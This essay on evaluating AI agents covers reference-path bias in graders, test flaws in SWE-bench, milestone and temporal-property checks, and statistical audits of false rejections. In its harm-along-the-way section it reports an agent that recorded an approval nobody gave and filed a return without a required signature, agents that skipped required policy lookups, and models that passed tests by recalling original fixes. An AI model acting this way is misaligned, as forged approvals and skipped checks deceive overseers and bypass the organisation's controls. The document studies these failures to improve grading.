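When a check rejects correct work, it is easy to blame the agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, found 28 defects in its own checks. Of these, 24 caused the checks to reject correct work and two caused them to accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model.

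### Harm along the way

The first premise fails when the user or someone else also cares how the agent got the result. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents break rules that keep them from reaching a goal. In it, Muse Glimmer 30B recorded an approval nobody had given and then submitted a regulatory return without the finance chief's signature. A check only for a submitted return would have passed this run.

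A more ordinary case is a run that reaches the correct final state even though the agent skipped a check the policy required, which Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) call a near-miss in *Near-Miss*. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counted these omissions in runs that had passed their outcome checks. An ordinary agent made 25.4% of its successful changes to the airline's database, and 47.6% of those to the shop's database, without first doing a required lookup. The audit used a fixed list of required lookups, so it may also have counted agents that got the same information from a different call.

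Grading only the outcome can change how models rank, because it ignores rule violations. In the retail tasks of τ-bench, Cao and colleagues found that Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in 68% of runs and Kimi-K2-Thinking in 61%. When they counted only successes without a violation, Mistral-Large-3 fell to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking to 27%, which reversed their order.

An outcome score also does little to help a developer find a fault. Mullen and Gunderman describe teams that see a benchmark score move by a few points and have no idea why, and recommend adding small tests of single behaviours, such as whether the agent asks a question when a request is vague.

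### When an outcome check contains a reference

Grading the result requires a correct final state to compare against, which often comes from running a reference path. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), τ-bench produces its target database state from a recorded sequence of tool calls. Any path that leads to the same state passes, which is a great improvement on comparing the calls, but a valid path that leaves a different state fails.

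In the refund example, the reference leaves a refund record for $35. The damage-claim tool also pays the customer $35, but it leaves a claim record instead. Comparing the whole database would fail an agent that used this tool, even though the company accepts that route. Checking only that the customer received $35 would pass that agent, but it would also pass one that put a hold on the customer's account and never lifted it. The tester therefore has to list what may change and what must stay the same, rather than copy the final database from one run.

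Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks with this fault. The task definition left out a legitimate alternative, which the grader's plain-language condition accepted but its database comparison penalised.

Even a single number can be too strict a reference. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. One fault was that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After this and other faults were fixed, and with less restrictive software around the model, the score was 95%.

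### Tests written around one patch

Software tests look like a model of outcome grading, because they run the code and don't ask how the programmer wrote it. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, that the project's developers have already resolved. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It then writes a patch, and the benchmark runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen:

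- FAIL_TO_PASS tests, which fail on the old code and should pass once the agent has fixed the issue;
- PASS_TO_PASS tests, which pass on the old code and should still pass, to show that the patch broke nothing else.

A patch must pass every test in both sets. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests come from the pull request, the package of changes that fixed the issue. The developers wrote those tests to confirm their own fix, so the tests may depend on details that another correct fix wouldn't share.

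OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and *Multi-step SWE* (2026) reports that the review flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept 500 tasks and published them as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presents a second audit. It covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

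| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require particular details of the implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests require features that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

These 138 tasks aren't a random sample. Tests that reject correct work make a task hard to pass, so we expect them to be common among the tasks that a good model fails. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the full 500, and the audit didn't cover the other 362.

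In one task, the agent must make a tool that draws diagrams of code use Python's type hints. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the developers created for their fix but that isn't mentioned in the issue. A patch that reads the type hints correctly but has no function of that name fails with an import error. In another task, the tests check all three issues fixed by the pull request, but the agent sees only one of them.

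An agent can pass such tests by reproducing the original fix from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1.

To estimate the effect on the leaderboard, Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, asked two language models whether every reasonable fix would pass each task's tests. On tasks where the answer was already known, the pair of models flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those with sound tests. The models flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%). Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the flagged tests. Each new version still had to reject the unfixed code and accept the developers' fix and the agents' patches that had already passed.

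Aggarwal and Hu reran 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best public submissions, and 61% passed. One had failed because it stored a length limit as the text "255" instead of the number 255, although the web page it produced was identical. If every such patch is correct, 28 of the 30 submissions change rank. Here are two of them:

| | JoyCode | An entry using GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, original tests | 373 | 359 |
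| Further patches that pass the looser tests | 33 | 60 |
| Total | 406 | 419 |
| Rank, before and after | 14th, 24th | 23rd, 14th |

JoyCode led by 14 tasks, but the GPT-5.2 entry had 27 more patches than JoyCode that only the stricter tests rejected, so their order reverses. This meets the condition for misranking described earlier, with patches in place of steps.

The loosened tests probably accept some wrong patches too, and Aggarwal and Hu call the gains an upper bound. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed, and most of the newly passing patches they inspected were incomplete fixes. If only half of the patches each entry gained from the loosened tests were correct, JoyCode and the GPT-5.2 entry would have about the same score.

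OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in place of Verified, but it had the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks were broken, with overly strict tests among the main causes, and withdrew the recommendation. The Decoder reports that one task's description specified one space, while its hidden test required two. According to VentureBeat, the company Datacurve found that Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions, compared with 1.1% for its own benchmark, DeepSWE. Datacurve has an obvious interest in this result, which is based on 30 tasks from each benchmark and a language model's judgment of which solutions were correct.

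Adding tests can make the bias worse. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests to Verified to catch wrong patches that the original tests accepted. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), *SWE-ABS* then found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to the reference patch's behaviour, and revised or removed those tests.

It is safer to base tests on the specification that the agent receives. *Multi-step SWE* does this where it can, for example by running the official test suite of the Lua programming language. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that writes checks automatically, recommends making each check as loose as possible while still distinguishing correct work from incorrect work. For example, a check might look at an error's type but ignore the wording of its message.

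### Required steps, forbidden actions and properties

Between grading the whole path and grading only the outcome, a tester can require a few events and forbid others. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, call the required events milestones and the forbidden ones minefields. Milestones can have a necessary order, as in the partial-order graphs described earlier. The score is

$$\text{score}=\text{score}_{M+}\times\mathbf{1}[\text{score}_{M-}=0]$$

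where $\text{score}_{M+}$ is the average match with the milestones, from 0 to 1, and $\text{score}_{M-}$ is the match with the minefields. Any match with a minefield reduces the whole score to zero.

In one ToolSandbox task, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. The task has four milestones: the service is on, the agent has called `search_contacts`, it has called `send_message`, and the message database contains the right text for the right number. The first and last describe results, but the middle two require specific tool calls. An agent that got the number by asking the user could miss the second milestone and score only about 0.75, even though the message reached the right person.

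The same thing happens in the refund task if a tester takes a milestone from the five-call reference. For example, the tester might write the company's rule about working out the amount before paying as "the agent calls `check_policy`". The table compares that milestone with the property "a policy check comes before any payment", which doesn't name a tool.

| Attempt | Valid? | Outcome only | Outcome and `check_policy` milestone | Outcome and property |
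|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-call reference | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Three-call route, where `refund_order` checks the policy | Yes | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Pays $35, then calls `check_policy` | No | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Guesses $35 and never checks | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Checks the policy, then pays $53 | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The outcome check accepts two invalid attempts. Adding the milestone catches one of them but also rejects the valid three-call route, so the bias returns. The property grades all five attempts correctly.

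*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) writes a rule of this kind in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events:

$$(\neg\,\text{Call}(r)\;U\;\text{Call}(c))\;\vee\;G\,\neg\,\text{Call}(r)$$

Here $r$ is the refund tool, $c$ is the tool that checks the policy, $U$ means "until" and $G$ means "always". The formula is true if the agent doesn't call the refund tool until it has called the checking tool, or if it never calls the refund tool.

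This version still names tools. If $r$ covers both refund tools and $c$ is `check_policy`, the formula rejects the three-call route. If $r$ is only `issue_refund`, the formula doesn't cover payments by any other tool. The tester can avoid both problems by replacing the calls with the events "money moved" and "policy checked" and having each tool record the events it causes. `refund_order` then records both events in one step, which the formula allows because it forbids payment only at steps before the policy check.

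Someone has to maintain the list of which tools cause which events, and the bias comes back if a new refund tool checks the policy but doesn't record the check. But this is done once per tool, so it should take much less work than collecting alternative paths for hundreds of tasks.

An agent can make its calls in the right sequence and still check the wrong order or ignore what it finds. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) defines a "Before" rule that can also set conditions on the inputs and outputs of the earlier call. A tester could use it to require that the check concerned the same order and returned the amount the agent then paid. Even so, *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) describes an agent that looked up who had approved a request, mistook a junior analyst for the finance controller, and carried on. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) therefore scores whether the evidence an agent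 gathered concerns the right case and supports its action.

Some properties must hold at every moment. An agent could refund $35 twice, notice the mistake and reverse one payment. The final total is right, but a rule that the customer never receives more than $35 would still catch the error.

### Which grader for which purpose

The right grader depends on what the developer wants to learn.

| Purpose | Suitable grader | What it gives up |
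|---|---|---|
| Regression test on one agent | Saved trajectory or required calls | Credit for valid new routes |
| Comparison of different agents' capabilities | Outcome, checked against the task's specification | Harm along the way, and clues to why a run failed |
| Safety check | Forbidden actions and properties | Rules that nobody wrote down, and usefulness |

Saved trajectories are useful for detecting changes in one agent. But a model's output varies from run to run, so Mullen and Gunderman advise tracking the pass rate over many runs instead of blocking a change because of one failure.

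The outcome is usually the fairest basis for comparing capabilities, but only if the tester wrote the check from the specification. When the task includes rules about the path, the tester also needs property checks.

A safety check alone would give full marks to an agent that does nothing, so *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports success, forbidden side effects and excessive refusals separately. It uses reference paths to confirm that each task is possible and to work out what counts as completion, but agents don't have to follow them.

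The tester also has to decide which violations should cancel a success. *Willful Disobedience* found at least one procedural violation in 48 of the 58 runs with a perfect score on τ². The most common violation across its Claude runs was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which happened in 128 of 140 runs. Few customers would notice this, so it is a much weaker reason to fail a run than paying before checking the policy. A grader that failed every run containing it would reject at least 91% of the Claude runs.

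## How to measure the bias

To find out whether a reference-based ranking is sound, a tester needs to know how many valid runs the grader rejected and which agents they came from. For agent $i$, the false-rejection rate is

$$r_i=\frac{\text{valid runs of agent }i\text{ that the grader rejects}}{\text{all valid runs of agent }i}$$

If the grader never accepts an invalid run, an agent with a true success rate of $S_i$ scores $S_i(1-r_i)$, where $r_i$ is the share of its valid runs that the grader rejects. If $r_i is the same for every agent, the ranking doesn't change. The better agent falls behind if its rejection rate exceeds its rival's by enough to outweigh its true lead, which is another form of the earlier reversal condition.

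Audits usually report a different number, the share of rejected runs that were valid. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They found that 16 (10.7%) had completed the task and another seven had failed because the task was broken. These benchmarks mostly check answers and final states, not paths.

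If 10.7% of an agent's rejected runs are actually valid, the false-rejection rate still depends on how many runs the grader rejects. For an agent that scores 80%, the true success rate would be 82.1%, and the grader would have rejected 2.6% of the valid runs. For an agent that scores 20%, the true rate would be 28.6%, and the grader would have rejected 30% of the valid runs.

### The audit

A tester can estimate the false-rejection rate for each agent as follows.

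1. Run every agent on the same tasks, grade the runs against the reference, and record each agent's match rate $m$.
2. Draw a random sample of non-matching runs from every agent, including the ones at the bottom of the ranking.
3. Remove the agent's name and the reference path. Give reviewers the task, its rules, the trajectory and the final state.
4. Have two reviewers judge separately whether each run reached the goal, kept the constraints and caused no forbidden side effect. A third settles disagreements.
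5. Work out $v$, the share of each agent's non-matching runs that are valid, and correct its score.
6. Draw a random sample of matching runs too, and count the invalid ones.
7. Check whether the corrected order differs from the original by more than the margin of error.

If every matching run is valid, the corrected score is

$$\hat S=m+(1-m)\,v$$

because the agent keeps its matches and gains the valid share of the rest. Here is a made-up pair of agents:

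| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate, $m$ | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Valid share of non-matching runs, $v$ | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Corrected score | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| False-rejection rate | 4% | 21% |

A gains 0.03 and B gains 0.16, so B moves from ten points behind to three points ahead.

Reviewers should also be able to answer "unclear", since a saved trajectory may lack the screenshot needed to judge whether the run was valid. Dong and colleagues put five of their 150 runs in this category. The tester can calculate the scores twice, counting the unclear runs once as valid and once as invalid. If 5% of B's non-matching runs were unclear, B's corrected score would differ by 0.02 between the two calculations, which is most of its lead.

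### How many labels the new order needs

Suppose reviewers label $n$ non-matching runs from each agent. If we treat the match rates as known, the standard error of the difference between the corrected scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-m_A)^2\,v_A(1-v_A)+(1-m_B)^2\,v_B(1-v_B)}{n}}$$

With 100 labels per agent, the standard error is 0.022, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.042. B's lead of 0.03 is well within that margin. With 200 labels per agent, the margin falls to just under 0.030, so the lead is barely significant.

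Even 200 labels per agent are probably too few. If B's true lead is 0.03, about half of audits this size will by chance find a smaller lead, which would be inconclusive. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the tester would need about 400 labels per agent. The tester could manage with slightly fewer labels in total by giving B a larger share, because B has more non-matching runs and a more even mix of valid and invalid ones, which makes its score harder to estimate precisely. About 240 labels for B and 110 for A would be as informative as 200 for each.

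An audit that treats $m$ as known can only show which agent did better on these runs. Estimating which would do better on new tasks of the same kind adds error from the choice of tasks. Even with 1,000 independent runs per agent, all correctly labeled, the margin would be about 0.038. Giving both agents the same tasks usually reduces the margin, because a hard task tends to lower both scores.

Small samples can also make a grader look better than it is. Dong and colleagues found no valid runs among 24 failures from WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks, compared with 5 of 23 from the web benchmark WebArena. But even if nearly 12% of all WorkArena failures were valid runs, a sample of 24 would contain none about one time in twenty.

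### Matching runs that should have failed

An audit that looks only at rejected runs can only raise scores. If the matching rule ignores arguments, it may have passed the $53 refund, and if the reference itself breaks a rule, every agent that copies it gets an undeserved pass. When a share $a$ of an agent's matching runs is invalid, the corrected score becomes

$$\hat S=m(1-a)+(1-m)\,v$$

Suppose reviewers find that 5% of A's matches and 10% of B's are invalid. A's score falls to 0.695 and B's to 0.700, which nearly eliminates B's lead. If reviewers find no invalid matches in a sample of 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would lower A's score by about two points.

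Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their study can't detect undeserved passes. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) checked for both kinds of error on OSWorld-Verified, the live desktop tasks used to test OpenCUA. Its researchers reviewed every run that the test scripts had passed and found no undeserved passes. Two annotators then reviewed the failures of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One found 37 runs that should have passed and the other found 35, with 34 in common. The researchers attribute these false rejections mainly to ambiguous instructions and to tasks that can be completed in several ways. When the annotators disagreed, the researchers kept the script's verdict, which makes their count of false rejections conservative.

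Those scripts seem to make almost all their mistakes in one direction. A rule that compares only tool names might err in the other direction, so this result is a poor reason to skip the matching runs.

### Whether reviewers should see the reference

Translation researchers have disagreed about whether a reference biases human raters. In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) had 20 people rate the same 100 machine translations from Chinese. Each of four groups of five raters used a different human translation as the reference and rated, from 1 to 5, how much of its meaning each machine translation conveyed.

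The four groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. Raters with the same reference agreed with each other slightly more often than raters with different ones (a kappa of 0.197 compared with 0.163, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The output "But all this is beyond the control of you" got 3.4 from the group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" and 2.0 from the group whose reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself." Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the references had strongly biased the raters.

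But a low score in the second group isn't necessarily a bias. The question was about what the human translation means, and being unable to choose isn't quite the same as having no control.

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reanalysed the data and found errors in the confidence intervals. Once corrected, the intervals for the two kappas overlapped. They also pointed out that two individuals with the same reference could differ by 0.97 points in their average rating, more than the 0.76 points between the groups. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the average of five raters should vary much less than a single rater's. Judging from the spread within the groups, chance alone would put the four group averages about 0.3 points apart. The difference between the groups was probably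 not just chance, although real differences in meaning between the references may have caused it.

Ma and colleagues then ran a better test, in which professional translators corrected each machine output after seeing only the source and that output. Raters compared the original output with this corrected version in one round and with an ordinary reference in the other. The corrected version differs from the output only where the output was wrong, so comparing the two shouldn't penalise a valid choice of words.

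| Scores against an ordinary reference | Correlation, Chinese to English | Correlation, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.885 | 0.854 |
| BLEU | 0.399 | 0.588 |

The correlations are with the human scores based on the corrected versions. Differences in wording evidently affect people's scores far less than they affect BLEU, and Ma and colleagues found no significant evidence of bias in the human scores. But the test covered only 170 translations and didn't compare systems. A small bias against one system's style could still matter when the difference between systems is three points.

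Fomicheva and Specia recommend judging a translation against its source, which for an agent means judging the run against the task and its rules. That seems right for an audit, since hiding the reference takes little effort and removes doubt about whether it influenced the verdict. But without the reference, reviewers may make mistakes when the answer is hard to work out. A reviewer who misreads the refund policy may pass the $53 refund, and in the planning benchmark described earlier, one LLM judge made more mistakes of both kinds without the reference. A reviewer can therefore record a verdict first, then look at the reference and change the verdict only for a stated reason. If most changes are from valid to invalid because "the agent should have called `check_policy`", the tester has found reference bias in the reviewers.

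### An audit of reasoning chains

In *CONRAG*, Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues (2026) audited valid alternatives for five systems and published the counts. The systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from retrieved documents. Each question names two things, and the system must return a chain of links between them. The reference is the one chain recorded in an existing question-answering dataset. These chains are part of an answer rather than a record of actions, but the grading problem is the same.

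One question is what links Australia to Joseph Lyons' death in 1939. The reference goes through Robert Menzies, who succeeded Lyons as prime minister. ConRAG, the researchers' own system, went through Lyons himself and got no credit. Another reference connects Mickey Mouse to Walt Disney through Minnie Mouse. ConRAG's chain went through Ub Iwerks, who drew the first sketches of Mickey.

For 1,000 questions from the MuSiQue dataset, Bänziger and colleagues sorted the answers that reproduced no link of the reference. Most contained no chain at all, including 403 from ConRAG and 621 from PathRAG, one of the four rival systems. The researchers set these aside, along with chains that didn't connect the two endpoints, that named the reference's intermediate step differently, or that had no real intermediate step. Judges who didn't know which system had produced a chain then checked the remaining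 ones against the documents the system had retrieved. A chain was valid only if the documents supported every link.

| System | Matched the reference | Valid alternatives | Total | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConRAG | 380 | 70 | 450 | 16% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 300 | 58 | 358 | 16% |
| LightRAG | 276 | 40 | 316 | 13% |
| Naïve RAG | 253 | 55 | 308 | 18% |
| PathRAG | 238 | 20 | 258 | 8% |

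Bänziger and colleagues don't report the last two columns, which are calculated from the paper's tables. The order of the five systems stays the same, as they report. But ConRAG's lead over PathRAG grows from 142 questions to 192, so grading against one chain had understated it. LightRAG's lead over Naïve RAG shrinks from 23 questions to 8, far too small a gap to rank them on 1,000 questions. The same calculation on a second dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, also leaves the order unchanged.

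Judges accepted as valid 70 of the 80 chains they examined from ConRAG but only 20 of 41 from PathRAG. If the researchers had assumed that every different-looking chain was valid, they would have doubled PathRAG's gain.

The audit's totals are uncertain for two reasons. A "match" required only one link in common with the reference, so some matching chains may be wrong elsewhere, and the researchers didn't check for this. The totals also leave out answers that contained a reference link under a different name, 65 for Naïve RAG and 36 for LightRAG. Crediting these too would put Naïve RAG ahead by 373 to 352, so the order of the two systems depends on how strictly the grader compares names. However, nobody validated these answers individually, and a different name is a simpler problem than a different route.

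### Why every agent needs its own correction

It is tempting to audit one agent, or a mixture of runs from all of them, and apply the result to everyone. This can't repair a ranking. If every agent gets the same pooled share $\bar v$, its corrected score is

$$m+(1-m)\bar v=\bar v+m(1-\bar v)$$

which always rises with $m$. The agents therefore stay in their original order, whatever the audit finds. In the made-up example, 27% of all non-matching runs are valid. Applying that figure to both agents gives A 0.78 and B 0.71, although their true scores are 0.73 and 0.76.

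von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, measure this kind of error in translation metrics. They use data from all systems to estimate a function $f_G$, which predicts the human score that goes with each metric score. For system $k$, the expected deviation is

$$ED(k)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_G\big(m_k^{(j)}\big)-\mu_k^H$$

Here $m_k^{(j)}$ is the metric's score for the system's $j$-th translation, and $\mu_k^H$ is the system's average human score. A positive deviation means the metric overrates the system. The metric's system dependence is the largest deviation minus the smallest.

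They applied this to xCOMET, the learned metric mentioned earlier, using 15 systems that translated Chinese to English in 2023. Human scores are negative, and a score nearer zero means fewer or milder errors.

| System | Human score | Score predicted from xCOMET | Deviation | Rank by humans | Rank by xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.10 | −2.92 | −0.82 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | −2.31 | −2.80 | −0.49 | 2 | 1 |
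| NLLB-Greedy | −6.57 | −4.58 | +2.00 | 15 | 12 |

The system dependence is 2.82 points, which is more than the difference in human scores between the 1st and 11th systems. An xCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for Lan-BridgeMT but −10.2 for NLLB-Greedy. Yet xCOMET had the best correlation with human judgment of any metric in that year's contest, so a good overall correlation doesn't show that a metric is fair to each system.

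A large deviation doesn't prove unfairness either. Any noisy metric tends to pull its predictions towards the average, which makes the best systems look worse than they are and the worst look better, as in this table. The valid share $v$ can also differ between agents when the grader is fair. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of the valid runs of two agents, one of which succeeds 90% of the time and the other 50%. Then 47% of the stronger agent's non-matching runs are valid, compared with only 9% of the weaker agent's, even though the grader has treated both alike and ranked them correctly. The tester needs each agent's own $v$ to correct its score, but should compare the agents' false-rejection rates to decide whether the grader favours one of them.

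### Combining a judge with a few human labels

Labelling 200 runs from every agent is expensive. An LLM judge can label thousands cheaply but makes mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a small set of reliable labels with a large set of predictions. The method gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how good the predictions are.

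For an audit, the tester has the judge assess all of an agent's non-matching runs, and reviewers label a random sample of them. Let $g_j$ be 1 if the judge calls run $j$ valid and 0 otherwise, and let $y_j$ be the reviewers' verdict. With $L$ labelled runs and $U$ unlabelled ones, the simplest version of the estimate is

$$\hat v=\frac1U\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}g_j+\frac1L\sum_{\text{labelled}}(y_j-g_j)$$

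The first term is the judge's acceptance rate on the unlabelled runs. The second corrects that rate by the average difference between the judge's and the reviewers' verdicts on the labelled runs. Suppose agent B has 400 non-matching runs and reviewers label 100 of them. The judge accepts 135 of the other 300, or 45%. Among the labelled runs, the judge accepts 44 and the reviewers accept 39. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore five points too high, and the estimate is $0.45-0.05=0.40$.

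Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt the method to comparing two translation systems. They estimate the difference between the two systems' human scores on the same text, rather than each system's quality separately. They also multiply the automatic scores by a weight $\lambda$, which should be small when those scores predict human judgment poorly. The estimate remains unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and with the best $\lambda$ it is never less precise than using the human labels alone.

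When unlabelled texts far outnumber labelled ones, the share of human labels saved is approximately

$$\text{Corr}\big(Y_1-Y_2,\;F_1-F_2\big)^2$$

where $Y_1-Y_2$ is the difference between the systems' human scores on a text and $F_1-F_2$ is the difference between their automatic scores. A correlation of 0.8 would save about 64% of the labels, so 72 would do the work of 200. A correlation of 0.5 would save only 25%. The correlation concerns differences, so a judge can be good at telling easy tasks from hard ones and save very little if it can't tell which agent did better on the same task.

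The correction works only if the labelled runs are a random sample of the same agent's runs. A tester who measures the judge's errors on A's runs and applies them to B brings back the problem of the pooled correction. The method also assumes the reviewers are right, so any bias they have ends up in the estimate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work of this kind assumes that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier labels. If a tester keeps adding labels to whichever pair of agents looks closest, the ordinary confidence intervals no longer apply, and the tester needs a method designed for that, such as the paper's.

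A judge can also help choose which runs to label. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, drew half of a 100-run audit sample from each of its judge's two verdicts and then re-weighted the results. Suppose a judge calls 160 of B's 400 non-matching runs valid and 240 invalid, and reviewers label 50 from each group. If they find 45 valid runs in the first group and 5 in the second, half of the sample is valid. But the groups differ in size, so the correct estimate is

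$$v=\frac{160\times0.9+240\times0.1}{400}=0.42$$

With this design, reviewers see many of the runs most likely to be valid alternatives and also check those the judge would have rejected.

### Checks that need few labels or none

Before starting an audit, a tester can check whether the ranking changes when the references do. Someone who hasn't seen the original reference paths writes a new one for each task, and the tester rescores the saved runs against only the new set. If one agent leads on the original references and another leads on the new ones, the ranking depends on whose habits the references reflect.

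It is better to have several people write the new references. When Freitag and colleagues commissioned their additional translation, they shuffled the sentences so that different linguists worked on the same document and no document was entirely in one person's style. An unchanged ranking is weaker evidence than a changed one, because the new authors may share the old author's habits, as the translators in that study did.

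A tester can also plant runs that are known to be valid. For the refund task, this could mean running the three-call route on ten orders, confirming that each customer got the right amount, and submitting the trajectories to the grader under an invented agent's name. If the grader rejects nine of the ten, it handles this route badly. Whether this affects the ranking depends on how often each agent uses the route, which the tester can find by searching the saved trajectories for `refund_order`. If the route accounts for 5% of A's valid runs and 30% of B's, rejections on this route alone would give them false-rejection rates of about 4.5% and 27%. Like extra references, planted runs cover only the routes that the tester has thought of.

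Software can find risky tasks before any agent has run if it can list the possible routes. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) tests whether agents can trace a wrong figure in a database back to its cause. A diagnosis gets full credit only if it names the right cause and the agent inspected at least half of the items on an accepted evidence path. The researchers used the graph of dependencies among tables, views and other items to count the shortest routes from the visible error to its cause in all 64 tasks used for their ranking.

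Of the 64 tasks, 42 have a single shortest route and 22 have several. In seven tasks, an agent could follow one of the shortest routes, name the right cause and still fall below the 50% threshold. Four of these seven have only one shortest route, but the accepted path combines evidence from several visible errors, so one complete route covers less than half of it. Comparing each route with the threshold identified these four tasks, which counting alternative routes would have missed.

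Agents could have lost credit for valid alternative paths on the seven tasks, but no one knows how many did. The number of vulnerable tasks could also be higher, because the count leaves out longer routes that may be just as sensible. Some scores are so close that a single case could matter. Kimi K3 got full credit in 53.1% of 128 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 52.3%, a difference of one run. Kwok and colleagues warn against ranking models this close together. They have also prepared a form for experts to judge whether an alternative evidence path is acceptable, but have so far tried it only with simulated raters. The seven tasks would be a sensible place to start using it with real experts.
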